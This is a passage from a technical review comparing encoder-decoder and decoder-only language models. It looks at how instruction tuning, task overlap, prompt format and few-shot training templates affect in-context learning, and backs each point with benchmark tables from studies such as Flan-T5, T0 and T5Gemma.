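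A ceiling on accuracy does not explain why demonstrations help less after tuning. When scores are converted to odds, demonstrations multiply them by about 2.2 for the untuned encoder-decoder and 1.07 for the tuned one, and by about 1.7 and 1.03 for the decoder-only model. (These figures are rough because the averages include a translation task that has no accuracy score.) The pattern also holds at the other four sizes. In every pair of models, demonstrations add less to the tuned model's score than to the untuned one's, and their effect after tuning ranges from a loss of 2.1 points to a gain of 2.6.

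The architectures differ mainly in their scores before tuning. Without demonstrations, tuning raises the encoder-decoder's score by 12.52 points more than the decoder-only model's, and with demonstrations by 10.54 points more. Yet the tuned models end up within 2.3 points of each other. After tuning, the decoder-only model is slightly ahead at 2 billion weights but clearly behind at 1 billion, so the final order isn't stable enough to support a general claim.

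These figures are also relevant to the premise that untuned encoder-decoder models can't make good use of a prompt. The untuned 8-billion-parameter model gained more from demonstrations than its decoder-only counterpart did, but its score with demonstrations was still 8.24 points lower than the counterpart's.

It is hard to say how much of the 15.09 points comes from learning from examples. The models had to write out their answers, and they got no credit for writing anything other than a valid option. By a rough count, a model that guessed among the valid options on the eight clearly multiple-choice or yes-or-no tasks, and scored zero on the other five, would average about 21 over all 13. The untuned encoder-decoder scored 20.04 without demonstrations, so it must often have failed to answer in the right form. Demonstrations may have helped partly by showing it what an answer looks like.

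### How many of the test tasks are in the tuning data

Demonstrations may add so little after tuning because most of the 13 test tasks are also in the tuning data.

Longpre and colleagues list BoolQ, RTE, ARC (school science questions) and ANLI (a difficult entailment dataset) among the datasets in the Flan 2022 collection. A task list for the 2021 part of the collection on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets, includes three more. A separate listing there includes StrategyQA in the chain-of-thought part.

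| Relation to the Flan 2022 data | Test tasks |
|---|---|
| Dataset included, at least in part | BoolQ, RTE, ARC, ANLI, HellaSwag, TriviaQA, UnifiedQA, StrategyQA |
| Related data included | Translation: an older German–English set is in the 2021 part |
| Unclear from these lists | GSM8K, CommonsenseQA |
| Held out | MMLU, BIG-Bench Hard |

Eight of the 13 tasks are therefore held-in, and only two are clearly held-out. Longpre and colleagues include GSM8K (a set of school mathematics problems) and CommonsenseQA in their suite for testing chain-of-thought answers, which is separate from their held-in and held-out tests.

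Tuning adds 39.65 points to the encoder-decoder, but that gain includes whatever the model learned from thousands of solved training examples of the same tasks, so it does not measure only the value of learning to follow instructions. The decoder-only model's gain of 27.13 points includes the same thing. The comparison between architectures is therefore fair, but it compares how well each learns a set of tasks together.

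Flan-T5's own scores suggest that demonstrations add so little partly because the test tasks overlap with the tuning data. For the version with 3 billion weights, Longpre and colleagues report 73.8 percent without demonstrations and 74.8 percent with them on held-in tasks. Demonstrations help the tuned model much more on BIG-Bench Hard, which was held out, raising its score from 26.2 to 39.3 percent. But on MMLU, which was also held out, they raise the score only from 50.3 to 52.4 percent, so demonstrations can add little even when a task is absent from the tuning data.

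Results on small models also suggest that overlap matters for the gain from tuning. Wei and colleagues followed a stricter rule, keeping whole types of task out of the tuning data, and tuning lowered the scores of their decoder-only models with 8 billion weights or fewer. In the RedLLM experiment, tuning raised the scores of every decoder-only model in that range by 8.8 to 27.6 points when tested without demonstrations.

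Overlap can't be the whole explanation, though. Wang and colleagues' decoder-only model had 4.8 billion weights, and tuning raised its score on T0's held-out suite from 42.4 to 51.4. Wei and colleagues tuned models of different sizes on about 40 tasks and suggested that learning the tasks had filled the small models' capacity. If that were a general limit, the 4.8-billion-weight model should have reached it too.

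### Is the early gap a matter of format?

The decoder-only models do better before tuning. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that most of the difference arises because the decoder-only objective is closer to the form of the tests, and that little of it reflects a difference in ability.

There is good evidence that RedLLM's low zero-shot scores understate what it learned in pretraining. With 8 billion parameters, it predicts ordinary text about as well as the decoder-only model with 4 billion when both receive 1,024 tokens of context. But it scores 20.04 on the tasks without demonstrations, against 28.12 for the smaller decoder-only model, and 35.13 against 38.79 with demonstrations. Something other than skill at predicting text must account for these gaps. RedLLM's zero-shot average also hardly changes with size, rising from 18.11 at 150 million parameters to 20.04 at 8 billion, while its predictions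 of ordinary text keep improving. A model that had learned more but couldn't produce it in the required form would show this pattern. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the zero-shot prompts were unsuitable, a possibility that other researchers have tested with better prompts.

Prompt wording also mattered in Wang and colleagues' tests. The EleutherAI prompts tend to present a task as text to continue, while T0's explain the task to a reader. On the tasks that the suites share, every model scored higher with the EleutherAI prompt than with the average T0 prompt, and the difference was largest for untuned decoder-only models.

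Demonstrations reduce the decoder-only lead from 11.09 points to 8.24 at 8 billion weights, but not at 4 billion, where the lead is 8.73 without them and 8.78 with them. This suggests that unfamiliar format isn't the main problem, because showing the model what the task and its answers look like should then close much of the gap. A mismatch in input length could also contribute, since RedLLM's encoder always received exactly 1,024 tokens in pretraining and most prompts are probably much shorter. Nobody has tested whether varying that length would help.

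Zhang and colleagues rely mostly on the fact that the gap disappears after tuning. But tuning taught both models most of the test tasks, which could close the gap whatever caused it. Wang and colleagues' experiment is a useful check because few of its test tasks were in the tuning data. Among their models pretrained on language modelling, the decoder-only lead over the encoder-decoder grew with tuning, from 4.3 points to 6.2 on the EleutherAI suite and from 0.7 to 5.6 on the T0 suite.

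Zhang and colleagues describe their result as similar to that of Wang and colleagues, but the encoder-decoder that performed best in 2022 was pretrained with span corruption. With the objective closest to RedLLM's, the two experiments had conflicting results. The 2022 models were pretrained on about a tenth as much text and had an older design, so overlap isn't the only possible reason for the conflict. Still, the conjecture explains the early gap better than it explains the recovery.

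### Two-way reading without a separate encoder

When tested without demonstrations after tuning, the 8-billion-parameter RedLLM scores 1.43 points higher than the decoder-only model. This might be because it has a separate encoder or because it reads the input in both directions. To separate these explanations, Zhang and colleagues tuned the decoder-only model again with the causal mask removed from its input, making it a non-causal decoder during tuning and testing.

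| 8 billion weights, after tuning | No demonstrations | With demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder-decoder | 59.69 | 61.32 |
| Decoder-only | 58.26 | 59.02 |
| Decoder-only, input read in both directions | 63.03 | 62.54 |

Letting the single-stack model read in both directions added 4.77 points without demonstrations and 3.52 with them, enough to put it ahead of RedLLM. Without demonstrations, it beat RedLLM at all five sizes. The encoder-decoder's small advantage after tuning therefore doesn't require a separate encoder. However, RedLLM needs much less computation for each example, and Zhang and colleagues still find that it gives the best results for a given amount of computation.

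The four-score pattern remains with two-way reading, where demonstrations lower the tuned model's score by 0.49 points. So neither the causal mask nor the second stack explains why demonstrations are redundant after tuning.

Wang and colleagues had tried the same switch and found almost no effect. They took a decoder-only model pretrained on 219 billion tokens of language modelling and tuned it with one-way and with two-way attention. Two-way attention changed its score from 51.3 to 52.3 on the EleutherAI suite and from 52.1 to 52.0 on T0's. The score on T0's suite was higher, at 54.9, when the last 51 billion tokens of pretraining were span corruption with two-way attention. Their 10,000 tuning steps may have been too few for a model to learn to use a new attention pattern. Zhang and colleagues tuned for up to 190,000 steps, though on different data.

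Zhang, Moiseev and colleagues (2025) ran a third test in *Encoder-Decoder Gemma*. They turned Gemma 2, the predecessor of Gemma 3, into encoder-decoder models by copying its weights and pretraining further, the same recipe later used for T5Gemma 2. In one version, with 2 billion weights in each stack, they kept the encoder's causal mask. After tuning, that version averaged 41.7 on their benchmarks, compared with 46.4 for the version with the usual two-way encoder and 39.0 for Gemma 2 itself. Most of the improvement over Gemma 2 thus depends on the encoder's two-way attention. The remaining 2.7 points could come from the separate stacks, the doubled number of weights or the extra pretraining.

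### Encoder-decoder models made from Gemma

The main results of *Encoder-Decoder Gemma* seem to repeat the RedLLM pattern in stronger models. Before tuning, the encoder-decoder with 2 billion weights per stack leads Gemma 2 by 1.8 points on average, and the one with 9 billion per stack leads by 1.4. After tuning, which here includes reinforcement learning from human feedback, the leads grow to 7.1 and 4.9 points. Google released the models as T5Gemma in July 2025. In the announcement, *T5Gemma*, Zhang, Suganthan and Hora (2025) say that the adapted architecture responds more effectively to instruction tuning.

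However, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the averages before and after tuning cover different benchmarks. Six benchmarks have published scores for all four models at both stages. The table gives the encoder-decoder's lead over Gemma 2 on each, in points.

| Benchmark | 2 billion, before | 2 billion, after | 9 billion, before | 9 billion, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | −5.1 | 11.7 | 0.2 | 4.9 |
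| GSM8K (mathematics) | 18.0 | 12.7 | 9.6 | 4.3 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 7.0 | 3.8 | 4.4 | 1.4 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 11.7 | 12.7 | 5.8 | 4.4 |
| MBPP (programming) | 7.0 | 6.2 | 3.6 | 5.6 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 7.9 | 4.3 | 1.2 | 6.1 |
| Average | 7.8 | 8.6 | 4.1 | 4.5 |

On the benchmarks used both before and after tuning, the encoder-decoder's average lead over Gemma 2 barely grows. The main exception is MMLU at the smaller size, where tuning raised the encoder-decoder from 46.8 to 61.5 percent and lowered Gemma 2 from 51.9 to 49.8. The lead on both mathematics benchmarks shrank at both sizes. Most of the widening in the headline averages therefore comes from the change of benchmarks, which makes those averages much weaker evidence that the encoder-decoder architecture responds better to tuning.

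T5Gemma 2, released in December 2025, gives a different result. Zhang and colleagues report scores before and after instruction tuning on BIG-Bench Hard, MBPP, HumanEval, GSM8K and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Averaged over these five benchmarks, the largest T5Gemma 2 was 0.7 points behind Gemma 3 before tuning and 4.3 ahead afterwards. The next size down led by 7.8 points before tuning and 21.7 afterwards. The two models were tuned with different recipes, which may account for some of T5Gemma 2's relative gains.

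The Gemma experiments are more informative about models before tuning. Zhang, Moiseev and colleagues also pretrained an encoder-decoder from scratch on 8 trillion tokens, with an objective like RedLLM's. With 2 billion weights per stack, it scored 47.1 before tuning, close to Gemma 2's 47.9. So an encoder-decoder that learns to continue text does not have to start far behind its rival, as RedLLM did. This model may have kept up because it had twice as many weights as Gemma 2, whereas RedLLM had the same number as its rival, or because it learned partly by imitating a stronger model's predictions.

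The researchers also checked whether the adapted models had simply benefited from more pretraining. They trained the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 on another 6 trillion tokens, which raised its score before tuning to 48.6, still below the adapted model's 49.7. They don't report this control's score after tuning, so we can't tell how much the extra pretraining contributed at that stage.

A model's score before tuning is a poor guide to its score afterwards. Across all their trial models, Zhang, Moiseev and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.97 between the two, but nearly all of that came from differences in size. Among models of the same size, the correlation averaged 0.42 and was not statistically significant. Estimating T5-LM's missing few-shot score from Flan-T5's would therefore be unreliable.

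Their fine-tuning results bear directly on the comparison Mosbach and colleagues wanted to make. They fine-tuned each model on the full training sets of seven SuperGLUE tasks with a new output layer, starting once from its weights before instruction tuning and once from its weights after. The encoder-decoder with 2 billion weights per stack averaged 88.1 percent from the untuned weights and 87.9 percent from the tuned ones. The larger one averaged 91.4 percent both times. Instruction tuning did not improve these averages, although it raised the same two models' MMLU scores with five demonstrations by 14.7 and 5.4 points.

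Instruction tuning did improve Gemma 2's fine-tuning scores, from 75.5 to 86.2 percent at the smaller size and from 82.5 to 89.8 percent at the larger. The tasks differ between prompting and fine-tuning, and scores around 90 leave little room for improvement. Still, for these encoder-decoder models, at least, instruction tuning seems to help prompting more than fine-tuning, so a comparison of the two that starts from instruction-tuned weights would favour prompting.

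## Experiments that prompt encoder-decoder models without instruction tuning

Encoder-decoder models without instruction tuning, such as RedLLM, have scored poorly when prompted. They may be unable to learn from demonstrations, or researchers may have prompted them in a format unlike anything in their pretraining. If the format is the cause, a better prompt could make these models usable for comparing fine-tuning with in-context learning.

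### Turning a few-shot prompt into a gap

A researcher can give a few-shot prompt the same form as T5's span-corruption pretraining, with a marker where text is missing, as in this entailment example:

1. Write a demonstration with its answer: "The shop closed at noon. Question: The shop was open all evening. Yes or No? No."
2. Add the new item without its answer: "I hate pigeons. Question: My feelings towards pigeons are filled with animosity. Yes or No?"
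3. Put a marker at the end, where the answer belongs, and give all of this text to the encoder.
4. Start the decoder's output with the same marker and check whether the model finds "Yes" or "No" more probable as the next word.

The prompt now resembles a passage with its last word missing. In *Exploiting the Potential of Seq2Seq Models as Robust Few-Shot Learners*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2023) tested this format on T5, T5-LM and T0, each with 11 billion weights, and on UL2, a 20-billion-weight model pretrained on a mixture of gap-filling tasks. For T5, they used T5.1.1, the release pretrained without supervised data. They scored each permitted answer by its probability, so a model could not fail by writing an invalid answer, as RedLLM could.

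The table shows average accuracy on eight SuperGLUE tasks.

| Number of demonstrations | 0 | 1 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5, plain prompt | 51.7 | 54.6 | 52.2 | 52.1 |
| T5, with marker | 52.9 | 65.5 | 59.5 | 59.1 |
| T5-LM, plain prompt | 56.0 | 50.4 | 56.6 | 56.9 |
| T5-LM, with marker | 59.5 | 61.7 | 58.8 | 59.7 |

The marker helped T5 most when the prompt contained a demonstration. It also helped T5-LM, even though that model's language-modelling adaptation had used no markers. The largest gain was 13 points, for UL2 with ten demonstrations and a prompt that also included a tag from UL2's pretraining. Lester and colleagues had seen little benefit from a marker, but they were training soft prompts and added it to the answers.

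With plain prompts, T5 had the same score on five of the eight tasks however many demonstrations it received, so it was probably giving the same answer to every question. In Lee and colleagues' detailed scores, this problem often returns with longer prompts even when the marker is used, although they write that the marker solves it. On BoolQ with the marker, T5 scored 86.1 percent with one demonstration but 61.5 percent with five, the same as its score without the marker. Its scores on three other tasks fell back in the same way.

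The placement of the new question matters even more than the marker. An experimenter can give the question to the encoder along with the demonstrations, or put it at the start of the decoder's text. With one demonstration, T5 scored 65.5 percent when the question was in the encoder and 45.0 percent when it was in the decoder. The 20.5-point gain that Lee and colleagues highlight for matching prompts to pretraining comes from this difference.

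### Encoding each demonstration separately

T5's pretraining passages were only 512 tokens long, which may explain why extra demonstrations hurt it. Lee and colleagues therefore split up the prompt. They pair the new question x with one demonstration zⱼ at a time and run the encoder on each pair:

hⱼ = encoder(zⱼ, x).

They then join the outputs h₁, …, hₖ end to end, and the decoder attends to all of them while it writes the answer. The encoder processes only one demonstration at a time. In tests on four tasks, this also stopped the order of the demonstrations from affecting accuracy.

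On a broader set of 11 tasks, T5 averaged 44.6 percent without demonstrations. This is no better than guessing or always giving the most common answer, for which the baselines in *FiD-ICL* (Ye, Beltagy and colleagues, 2023) average 44.7 percent. One demonstration raised T5's score to 55.2 percent. Ten demonstrations gave 51.6 percent in a single prompt and 58.7 percent when encoded separately. OPT-66B, a decoder-only model six times as large, scored 55.1 percent with ten demonstrations.

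T5's lead over OPT-66B comes from two tasks, CB (an entailment dataset) and WSC (where the model has to work out what a pronoun refers to).

| Ten demonstrations | T5, encoded separately | OPT-66B |
|---|---|---|
| CB | 77.9 | 56.8 |
| WSC | 65.2 | 36.5 |
| Average of the other nine tasks | 55.9 | 57.0 |
| Average of all 11 tasks | 58.7 | 55.1 |

The WSC result is weak evidence about skill. Always giving the more common answer would score 63.5 percent and always giving the rarer one 36.5 percent, so the two models may differ mainly in which answer they tend to give. T5 had also processed about a trillion tokens in pretraining, over three times as many as OPT. Still, T5 with 11 billion weights came close to OPT with 66 billion on the remaining tasks, which would be surprising if encoder-decoders without instruction tuning could not use prompts.

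It is less clear that T5 learns much from additional demonstrations. Outside CB and WSC, going from one demonstration to ten separately encoded ones added only 0.8 points. Separate encoding seems mainly to keep long prompts from hurting performance.

The method also works when the model has to write its answer, though less well. Lee and colleagues measured overlap with reference texts using ROUGE-L, which runs from 0 to 100. On one-sentence news summaries with five demonstrations, T5 scored 6.3 with a plain prompt, 21.6 with a marker, and 25.1 with both a marker and separate encoding, close to OPT-66B's 26.2. When T5 turned structured data into sentences with 32 demonstrations, its best score was 40.8, compared with 57.8 for OPT-66B.

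### The missing score for T5-LM

Flan-T5 and T0 both start from T5-LM. Lee and colleagues tested T5-LM and T0 on 11 tasks that were not in T0's tuning data. They scored each model with and without demonstrations, which gives the four scores needed to separate the effect of tuning from that of demonstrations.

| Average accuracy on 11 tasks | T5-LM | T0 |
|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations | 50.37 | 60.68 |
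| Five demonstrations, encoded separately | 53.64 | 61.00 |

By the formulas given earlier, the main effect is 8.8 points for tuning and 1.8 for demonstrations, and the interaction is about −3. Demonstrations add 3.3 points before tuning and 0.3 afterwards. RedLLM showed the same pattern, but most of its test tasks were in its tuning data. Since this experiment tested tasks that were left out of tuning, overlap can't be the only reason demonstrations add so little to a tuned model. But T0's tuning contained no demonstrations, and they might help Flan-T5 more.

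T5-LM gained much less from demonstrations than the unadapted T5 did. On RTE, the entailment dataset that Mosbach and colleagues also use, five demonstrations lowered T5-LM's score from 62.5 to 53.9 percent, near the 52.7 percent it would get by always giving the most common answer. Five demonstrations raised T5's score from 54.9 to 63.6 percent. The unadapted T5 therefore looks like the better choice for comparing fine-tuning with in-context learning on entailment, although adaptation was meant to make T5 easier to prompt.

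Even without demonstrations, the wording of a prompt can also change how much of a model's performance is credited to tuning. Webson and colleagues reported median scores over several prompts that explain the task. Lee and colleagues used one template per task, taken from a toolkit popular for testing decoder-only models, and added a marker.

| No demonstrations | T5-LM | T0 | Gain from tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
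| StoryCloze, Webson and colleagues | 48.9 | 94.7 | 45.8 |
| StoryCloze, Lee and colleagues | 72.9 | 76.0 | 3.1 |
| RTE, Webson and colleagues | 51.8 | 81.2 | 29.4 |
| RTE, Lee and colleagues | 62.5 | 82.0 | 19.5 |

On StoryCloze, the second kind of prompt helped the untuned model and hurt the tuned one, which nearly eliminated the gain from tuning. Much of what T0 learned for this task may have been how to respond to prompts in its training format. On RTE, most of the gain from tuning remained.

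### Writing an answer one word at a time

Gap-filling also causes problems when the answer is long, because the gaps in pretraining were short. In *Bidirectional Language Models Are Also Few-shot Learners*, Patel, Li and colleagues (2022) asked mT5, the multilingual version of T5, to translate by filling a gap, and it often wrote only the beginning of the translation.

Patel and colleagues solve this by running the model repeatedly, a method they call sequential autoregressive prompting. For example, to translate the Spanish sentence "Los árboles son importantes", they end the prompt with "English:" and a marker for missing text, and the model fills in a few words. They keep only the first word, "Trees", and run the model again on a prompt ending with "English: Trees" and a marker. They repeat this until the model writes a stop marker, which the demonstrations also contain.

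The model tested was an mT5 with 3.7 billion parameters, trained only on span corruption. The scores below measure how much its translations between English and Russian overlap with a reference translation, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Method | English to Russian | Russian to English |
|---|---|---|
| Two demonstrations, one run | 1.9 | 5.6 |
| Two demonstrations, keeping all the words from each run | 9.3 | 17.9 |
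| Two demonstrations, keeping the first word from each run | 20.1 | 26.9 |
| No demonstrations, keeping the first word from each run | 0.4 | 4.6 |

The last two rows are good evidence of in-context learning in an untuned encoder-decoder. All the prompts named the two languages and asked for a translation, but mT5 could barely translate until the prompt included two examples. The examples may have shown it what kind of output to write rather than taught it anything about Russian, but a base model would still need some ability to adapt to its prompt to use them.

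Across 182 language pairs, mT5 averaged 12.3 with two demonstrations, while XGLM, a multilingual decoder-only model with 7.5 billion parameters, averaged 12.2 with 32. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that the models' pretraining data and other settings differ, so the result does not prove that reading in both directions helps. The benefit of demonstrations also depends on the task. Sixteen demonstrations raised mT5's share of exactly correct answers on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, from 30.2 to 35.4 percent, but two made almost no difference to its news summaries.

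The method takes a lot of computation, since a 14-word translation requires 14 runs of the model. Patel and colleagues consider this much computation prohibitive for long texts. It hardly matters for entailment, because the answer is a single word.

They had more trouble with T5.1.1, which worked only if the prompt was about 512 tokens long, and they gave up on it. Lee and colleagues later got useful results from the 11-billion-parameter T5.1.1. Model size might explain the difference, and so might the format of Lee and colleagues' tests, most of which only required choosing between given answers.

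Patel and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning partly brings out an ability the model already has. Their results make this plausible, but T0 still scored 7.4 points higher than T5-LM when both had five demonstrations, so better prompting has not replaced tuning.

### Models trained to use demonstrations

Ye and colleagues also encode demonstrations separately. Their best model, with 3 billion weights, averaged 60.0 percent on 11 held-out tasks when given 16 demonstrations. But they had first trained it on T0's training tasks, using prompts that also contained 16 demonstrations. This supervised training taught the model to use demonstrations, so its score doesn't measure how well an untuned model would do. Flan-T5's scores have the same limitation because its training also included few-shot prompts.

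This training also did not make the model rely much on the demonstrations' answers. When Ye and colleagues replaced every label with a wrong one, the model's average on seven of the tasks fell only from 73.0 to 72.8 percent. By contrast, a version of T0 fine-tuned on 16 examples fell from 74.5 to 62.8 percent when those examples had wrong labels. Nobody has reported a wrong-label test for the untuned T5 that Lee and colleagues prompted, so that model may have learned the form of the task from its demonstrations rather than how the questions relate to the answers.

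### Fine-tuning the same untuned weights

Ye and colleagues applied both methods to untuned T5-LM as a control. The 3-billion-weight model averaged 49.5 percent on the seven tasks with 16 demonstrations, below the 52.3 percent expected from guessing or always giving the most common answer. Fine-tuning on 16 examples gave 55.5 percent, and a method that updates only a small part of the weights gave 58.1 percent.

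The prompts were probably at fault for this result, which seems to favor fine-tuning. They came from P3, the collection used to train T0, and GPT-J, a decoder-only model with 6 billion weights, also scored around chance with them. On COPA, which asks for the more likely cause or effect of an event, GPT-J scored between 47 and 54 percent with P3 prompts and 81 percent with GPT-3's, both without demonstrations. The largest T5-LM scored about 55 percent on COPA with P3 prompts and 71 percent with the template that Lee and colleagues used, even before they added a marker. So this control mostly shows how in-context learning performs with an unsuitable prompt.

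*Causal Reasoning Favors Encoders* (Roy, M and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the comparison that Mosbach and colleagues wanted, because it includes out-of-distribution tests. Roy and colleagues tested models on logic puzzles about whether a set of facts and rules implies a conclusion. One model was BART, an encoder-decoder with 139 million weights and no instruction tuning. They fine-tuned it on puzzles needing up to seven steps of reasoning, then tested it on puzzles needing up to 11 and on others with random strings of characters in place of ordinary words.

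Fine-tuned BART scored 74 percent on the first test and 55 percent on the second, where guessing would give about 50. Before fine-tuning, it gave a valid label on 1.3 percent of the first set and none of the second. Roy and colleagues found that adding up to five demonstrations barely changed the models' scores, but they don't describe a gap-filling prompt for BART. Fine-tuning also used 40,000 examples with the reasoning steps written out, while prompting used at most five. The experiment therefore can't show which method generalises better from the same information.

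Lee and colleagues and Patel and colleagues have shown that the premise behind excluding T5 is too broad. Untuned encoder-decoders can benefit from demonstrations if the prompt suits their pretraining, and the unadapted T5 does well enough on RTE to make a comparison worthwhile. The premise is more accurate for T5-LM. However, neither group fine-tuned the models it prompted or tested whether what the models learned from demonstrations transfers to a dataset like HANS, which is designed to detect shortcuts. Completing the comparison would require fine-tuning the same T5 on the same few RTE examples, with the marker in place, and testing both versions on HANS.

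Researchers could also run this experiment on the newer T5Gemma models. Zhang and colleagues pretrained some of them to continue text and others to fill gaps, so researchers could give each kind the prompt format that suits it and see whether the result changes. However, these models started from the weights of a decoder-only model, so they may also have kept its in-context learning ability.

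## Experiments that remove parts of the instruction-tuning data

Researchers test which parts of instruction tuning matter to Flan-T5 by changing the tuning data and keeping the starting model fixed, since better prompts for an untuned T5 can only show what that model is capable of. Longpre and colleagues tuned the 3-billion-weight T5-LM on the full Flan 2022 mixture, then tuned fresh copies on mixtures that each lacked one component. They tested every version with and without demonstrations in the prompt.

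### Training without demonstrations

One of these experiments removed the few-shot templates, so the model trained only on prompts without demonstrations. The table gives average scores as percentages and, in percentage points, how much demonstrations change them.

| Test | Full mixture, no demonstrations | Full mixture, with demonstrations | Change | No few-shot templates, no demonstrations | No few-shot templates, with demonstrations | Change |
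|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-in tasks | 73.8 | 74.8 | +1.0 | 72.5 | 62.2 | −10.3 |
| Chain-of-thought tasks | 35.8 | 34.1 | −1.7 | 38.9 | 28.6 | −10.3 |
| MMLU | 50.3 | 52.4 | +2.1 | 47.3 | 38.7 | −8.6 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 26.2 | 39.3 | +13.1 | 27.6 | 30.8 | +3.2 |
| BIG-Bench Hard, with written reasoning | 33.9 | 35.2 | +1.3 | 18.6 | 23.3 | +4.7 |

The two models started from the same weights and received demonstrations in the same way at test time, but only the fully tuned model's supervised training included prompts with demonstrations. On MMLU, demonstrations raise the fully tuned model's score by 2.1 points and lower the other model's by 8.6, a difference of 10.7 points. The difference is between 8.6 and 11.3 points on the held-in, chain-of-thought and plain BIG-Bench Hard tests. On BIG-Bench Hard with written reasoning, however, demonstrations help the fully tuned model slightly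 less than the other one. Overall, training on prompts with demonstrations must be responsible for much of Flan-T5's ability to use them.

Adding demonstrations to the prompt raises Flan-T5's score on BIG-Bench Hard by 13.1 points, but by only 3.2 points if the instruction-tuning data contains no few-shot templates. About three quarters of the gain therefore depends on earlier weight updates. Testing only the finished model would not reveal this, and the whole gain would look like in-context learning because the weights stay fixed while the prompt changes. The remaining 3.2 points show that a model can make some use of demonstrations without training on few-shot prompts, perhaps because the demonstrations show what an answer to an unusual task looks like.

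Training on prompts with demonstrations also affects scores on prompts without them. Longpre and colleagues found that making as little as 5 percent of the training prompts few-shot could greatly improve zero-shot scores, although they had expected a trade-off, especially in small models. Mixtures with 10 to 90 percent few-shot prompts did best. Their conclusion that mixing formats improves performance in every setting is slightly too strong, because the model trained without few-shot templates scored 3.1 points higher on zero-shot chain-of-thought tasks and 1.4 points higher on zero-shot BIG-Bench Hard. The abstract of the conference version has the more cautious wording "equivalent or stronger".

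### Did the training create the ability or preserve it?

Both models in this comparison were instruction-tuned, and Longpre and colleagues report no scores for T5-LM itself, so the results fit two explanations. T5-LM may have been almost unable to use demonstrations until training on few-shot templates gave it that ability. Or it may already have had some ability, which training on zero-shot prompts alone would have destroyed and the few-shot templates preserved.

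Lee and colleagues' results suggest that T5-LM had some ability to use demonstrations that instruction tuning could weaken, since separately encoded demonstrations helped it slightly. Such demonstrations made almost no difference to T0, which was trained without any, so training without demonstrations doesn't always make them harmful. Part of the 8.6-point loss on MMLU may occur because few-shot prompts are longer than the prompts the model was tuned on.

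It is also hard to infer from the loss on MMLU how demonstrations affect T5-LM. MMLU questions have four options, so a model that guesses scores about 25 percent with or without demonstrations. If T5-LM is near that level, demonstrations can't lower its score by 8.6 points. A loss that large would be possible only after tuning had taught the model to answer some of the questions.

*Contrast Matters* (Malu, Malu and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that training without demonstrations can damage a model's existing ability to use them. The team trained four decoder-only models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on one task at a time, such as translating from English into Lithuanian, Tamil, Hindi or German. After ordinary fine-tuning, which puts no demonstrations in the training prompts, the models made worse use of a closely related demonstration than before. When the prompt included one, the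 untuned models translated better than the fine-tuned ones. This supports the second history, but the models differ in architecture from Flan-T5 and were trained on single tasks.

### Which demonstrations the model trains on

Adding demonstrations to the training prompts doesn't guarantee that a model learns to use them. Malu and colleagues compared several ways of choosing them. In all of these, the model learns to produce the answer y to an input x after a context C of up to five solved examples, so training raises

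log p(y | C, x; θ).

In random contexts, the examples in C are related to x only by belonging to the same task, while in similar contexts they are the examples that share the most distinctive words with x. Malu and colleagues then tested each model on prompts whose demonstrations ranged from unrelated to nearly identical to the test item.

Models trained on random contexts had almost the same accuracy regardless of how closely the demonstrations matched the test item. When the prompt included a very similar example, they did worse than models trained without demonstrations. Models trained on similar contexts benefited from close matches, but in most settings they were the weakest when the prompt contained no close matches.

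To explain this, Malu and colleagues tracked three measures during training:

- Reliance on the weights: how similar the model's answer with random demonstrations is to its answer with none.
- Use of the context: whether the answer follows the closest demonstration when one of them is a paraphrase of the test item, with the correct answer attached.
- Blind copying: whether the model repeats an answer from the prompt that belongs to some other input, after the experimenters have shuffled the answers among the demonstrations.

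With random examples in the context, the model relied steadily more on its weights and less on the context, which makes sense because unrelated examples help little with the task. With similar examples, it learned less of the task in its weights and copied more from the context. When every example in the prompt is relevant, the model can copy without learning to select the right one.

A model that translates well from its weights can get a high copying score, because the correct answer is still in the prompt after shuffling, next to the wrong input. This probably doesn't explain the difference, though, since copying scores fell for the models trained on random contexts, which relied most on their weights.

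Malu and colleagues vary how closely the demonstrations match the training input. Some training prompts contain random examples, some contain similar ones, and some contain one similar example among random ones. In a fraction of the prompts, they also replace one demonstration with a paraphrase of the training input, paired with its correct answer. Models trained this way did about as well as the best alternative, or better, at all levels of similarity. Leaving out the paraphrases lowered accuracy on prompts with very close matches, and leaving out the similar real examples lowered it at medium similarity.

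If the demonstrations in Flan-T5's few-shot templates were drawn at random from the same dataset, as in most earlier work on training with demonstrations, Flan-T5 may also have learned to handle prompts that contain demonstrations without learning to make much use of their content. Many of its prompts also contain an instruction that already identifies the task, which makes the demonstrations even less necessary. Its gain from few-shot templates could then come largely from adapting to the format. Training on many tasks might counteract this, since the demonstrations then help identify the task. Running the three measures on Flan-T5 would show which effect is stronger.

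### The other ingredients

Longpre and colleagues also removed, one at a time, the chain-of-thought data, the inverted tasks (with input and output swapped), and the weights that balance the data sources. The table shows by how many points each removal raised or lowered the full model's score, and includes the few-shot templates for comparison.

| Removed | Held-in, zero-shot | Held-in, few-shot | MMLU, zero-shot | MMLU, few-shot | BIG-Bench Hard, zero-shot | BIG-Bench Hard, few-shot |
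|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought data | −0.5 | −1.6 | −2.8 | −5.5 | −8.0 | −9.3 |
| Inverted tasks | 0.0 | −0.7 | −8.6 | −11.2 | −7.8 | −15.1 |
| Balancing of sources | −2.6 | −1.7 | −4.9 | −6.6 | −11.1 | −15.0 |
| Few-shot templates | −1.3 | −12.6 | −3.0 | −13.7 | +1.4 | −8.5 |

On MMLU, every removal lowers the few-shot score more than it lowers the zero-shot score. The full model's 2.1-point benefit from demonstrations therefore nearly disappears, or turns slightly negative, when any one of the first three ingredients is removed. Such a small benefit can be credited only to the recipe as a whole. Demonstrations lower the score substantially only when the few-shot templates are removed.

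Removing the inverted tasks from the training data leaves the zero-shot held-in average unchanged at 73.8 percent but lowers the MMLU score by 8.6 points. Held-in scores alone can therefore miss how much a part of the training data helps on tasks the model has not trained on.

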